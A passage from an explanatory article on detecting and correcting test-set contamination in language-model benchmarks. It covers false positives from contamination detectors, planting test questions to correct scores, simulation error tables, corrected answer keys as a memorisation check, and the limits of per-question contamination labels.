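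Xu and colleagues call this a difference in calibration, meaning that the models' scores have different general levels, not that stated confidence differs from accuracy. When they added BLIP-2 to the comparison, it showed the same apparent signs of contamination as the medical models, although it was very unlikely to have had the same exposure to medical questions.

A second detector, which looked for questions that appeared among the 25 highest scores of two different models, failed in the same way. A large overlap seems suspicious because two random lists of 25 from a 1,061-question test would share fewer than one question on average. But BLIP-2's list overlapped with the others too. The same questions can be predictable for different models that have seen none of them, for example because the answers are short and common.

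Even close matches in the data can be misleading. Xu and colleagues compared the images in SLAKE, another medical test, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. They examined all 20 images that a strict search had flagged as near-duplicates. With one possible exception, each match paired images of different patients taken from the same angle with the same type of scan.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing software, are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared agents' performance on benchmark tasks and matched control tasks. Agents seemed somewhat better at finding the right file in the benchmark tasks, but the main confidence intervals all included zero. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that contamination was the cause, because the two sets of tasks could differ in other ways.

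### Planting questions to correct a score

Developers can do better than outsiders, because they can choose what goes into the training data. Wei and colleagues propose that they deliberately insert some test questions at random and use them to correct the final score:

1. Insert known numbers of copies of some questions and keep others out.
2. After training, use these questions to convert likelihood scores into probabilities of exposure.
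3. Estimate the probability that the model has seen each of the remaining test questions.
4. Give less weight to questions that the model has probably seen.

The last step can also use an estimate of how the model would have answered without exposure. Suppose a model gets a question right, there is an 80 percent chance that it has seen the question, and it would have had a 40 percent chance of getting it right without having seen it. The question then contributes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 points instead of a full point.

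Wei and colleagues simulated tests of 500 questions, of which 30 percent were contaminated, and used the uncontaminated twin's score as the target. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points:

| Contaminated questions | No correction | Less weight for probable exposure | Combined with estimated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
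| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

A single copy of a test question in the training data is hard to detect, but it does little to distort the score. Removing contaminated questions corrects the score best when there are more copies, provided those questions are a random sample of the test. If they are mostly hard, removing them leaves an easier test, and the score stays too high. If they are mostly easy, the model would have got many of them right anyway, so removing them makes the score less accurate.

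Singh and colleagues' method of choosing a threshold by its effect on scores had an error of 7.4 points when there was only one copy, compared with 1.8 points for no correction. About ten planted questions were enough to convert likelihood scores into usable probabilities when contamination was heavy, and Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as test questions.

The method's main limitation is that developers have to plan it before training, and outsiders can't add it later. The simulations also used only exact copies, so the method may correct less well for paraphrases.

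### Corrected answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key of a widely copied test can reveal whether a model has memorised the key. A model that has memorised it should repeat the wrong answers, even where a model that has learned the subject should give a different answer.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable test, which asks for the meaning of a word in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or a financial institution. Three lexicographers independently reviewed the doubtful questions, and any change required two of them to agree. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions that had no acceptable answer. The best models score about 95 percent on the corrected test.

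Models whose answers match most of the changes to the answer key probably aren't just reproducing the old key. But a panel of models chose which questions the lexicographers reviewed, so the changes may be concentrated on questions where models already tended to differ from the old key. This would make any model look less dependent on the old key than it is.

A model that gives an old, incorrect answer may not have memorised it. It may have made the same mistake as the original annotators, or the correction may be debatable. The three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard questions (kappa 0.537). The test also stops working once models train on the corrected key.

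### Using a label for one question

Even a fairly good detector gives weak evidence about any single question. Suppose a model has seen 100 out of 1,000 questions, and a detector flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 80 questions the model has seen and 90 it hasn't, so a flagged question is slightly more likely to be unseen than seen.

Labels are more useful for choosing a subset of questions and checking whether a result depends on it. But leaving out the flagged questions doesn't guarantee a clean test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* that contaminated questions often remain in the subsets that detectors select as clean.

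The remaining questions may also make up a very different test. When Meng and colleagues removed the high-risk questions from Know2Guess, 336 answerable ones were left:

| Model | Accuracy on all 867 answerable questions | Accuracy without high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 51% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 27% |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 30% | 53% |
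| FLAN-T5-XL | 20% | 49% |

On the supposedly cleaner test, the best model is FLAN-T5-Base, the smallest of the nine. About half of the remaining questions are about commonsense, so this result doesn't show that the larger models relied on contamination. A fairer check would remove the high-risk questions within each subject and keep the original balance of subjects. If the ranking still changed, testers would have a reason to investigate further, for example by writing new questions on the same facts.

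A changed ranking still wouldn't show that a model had memorised any particular question, such as the one about Fermi's reactor.
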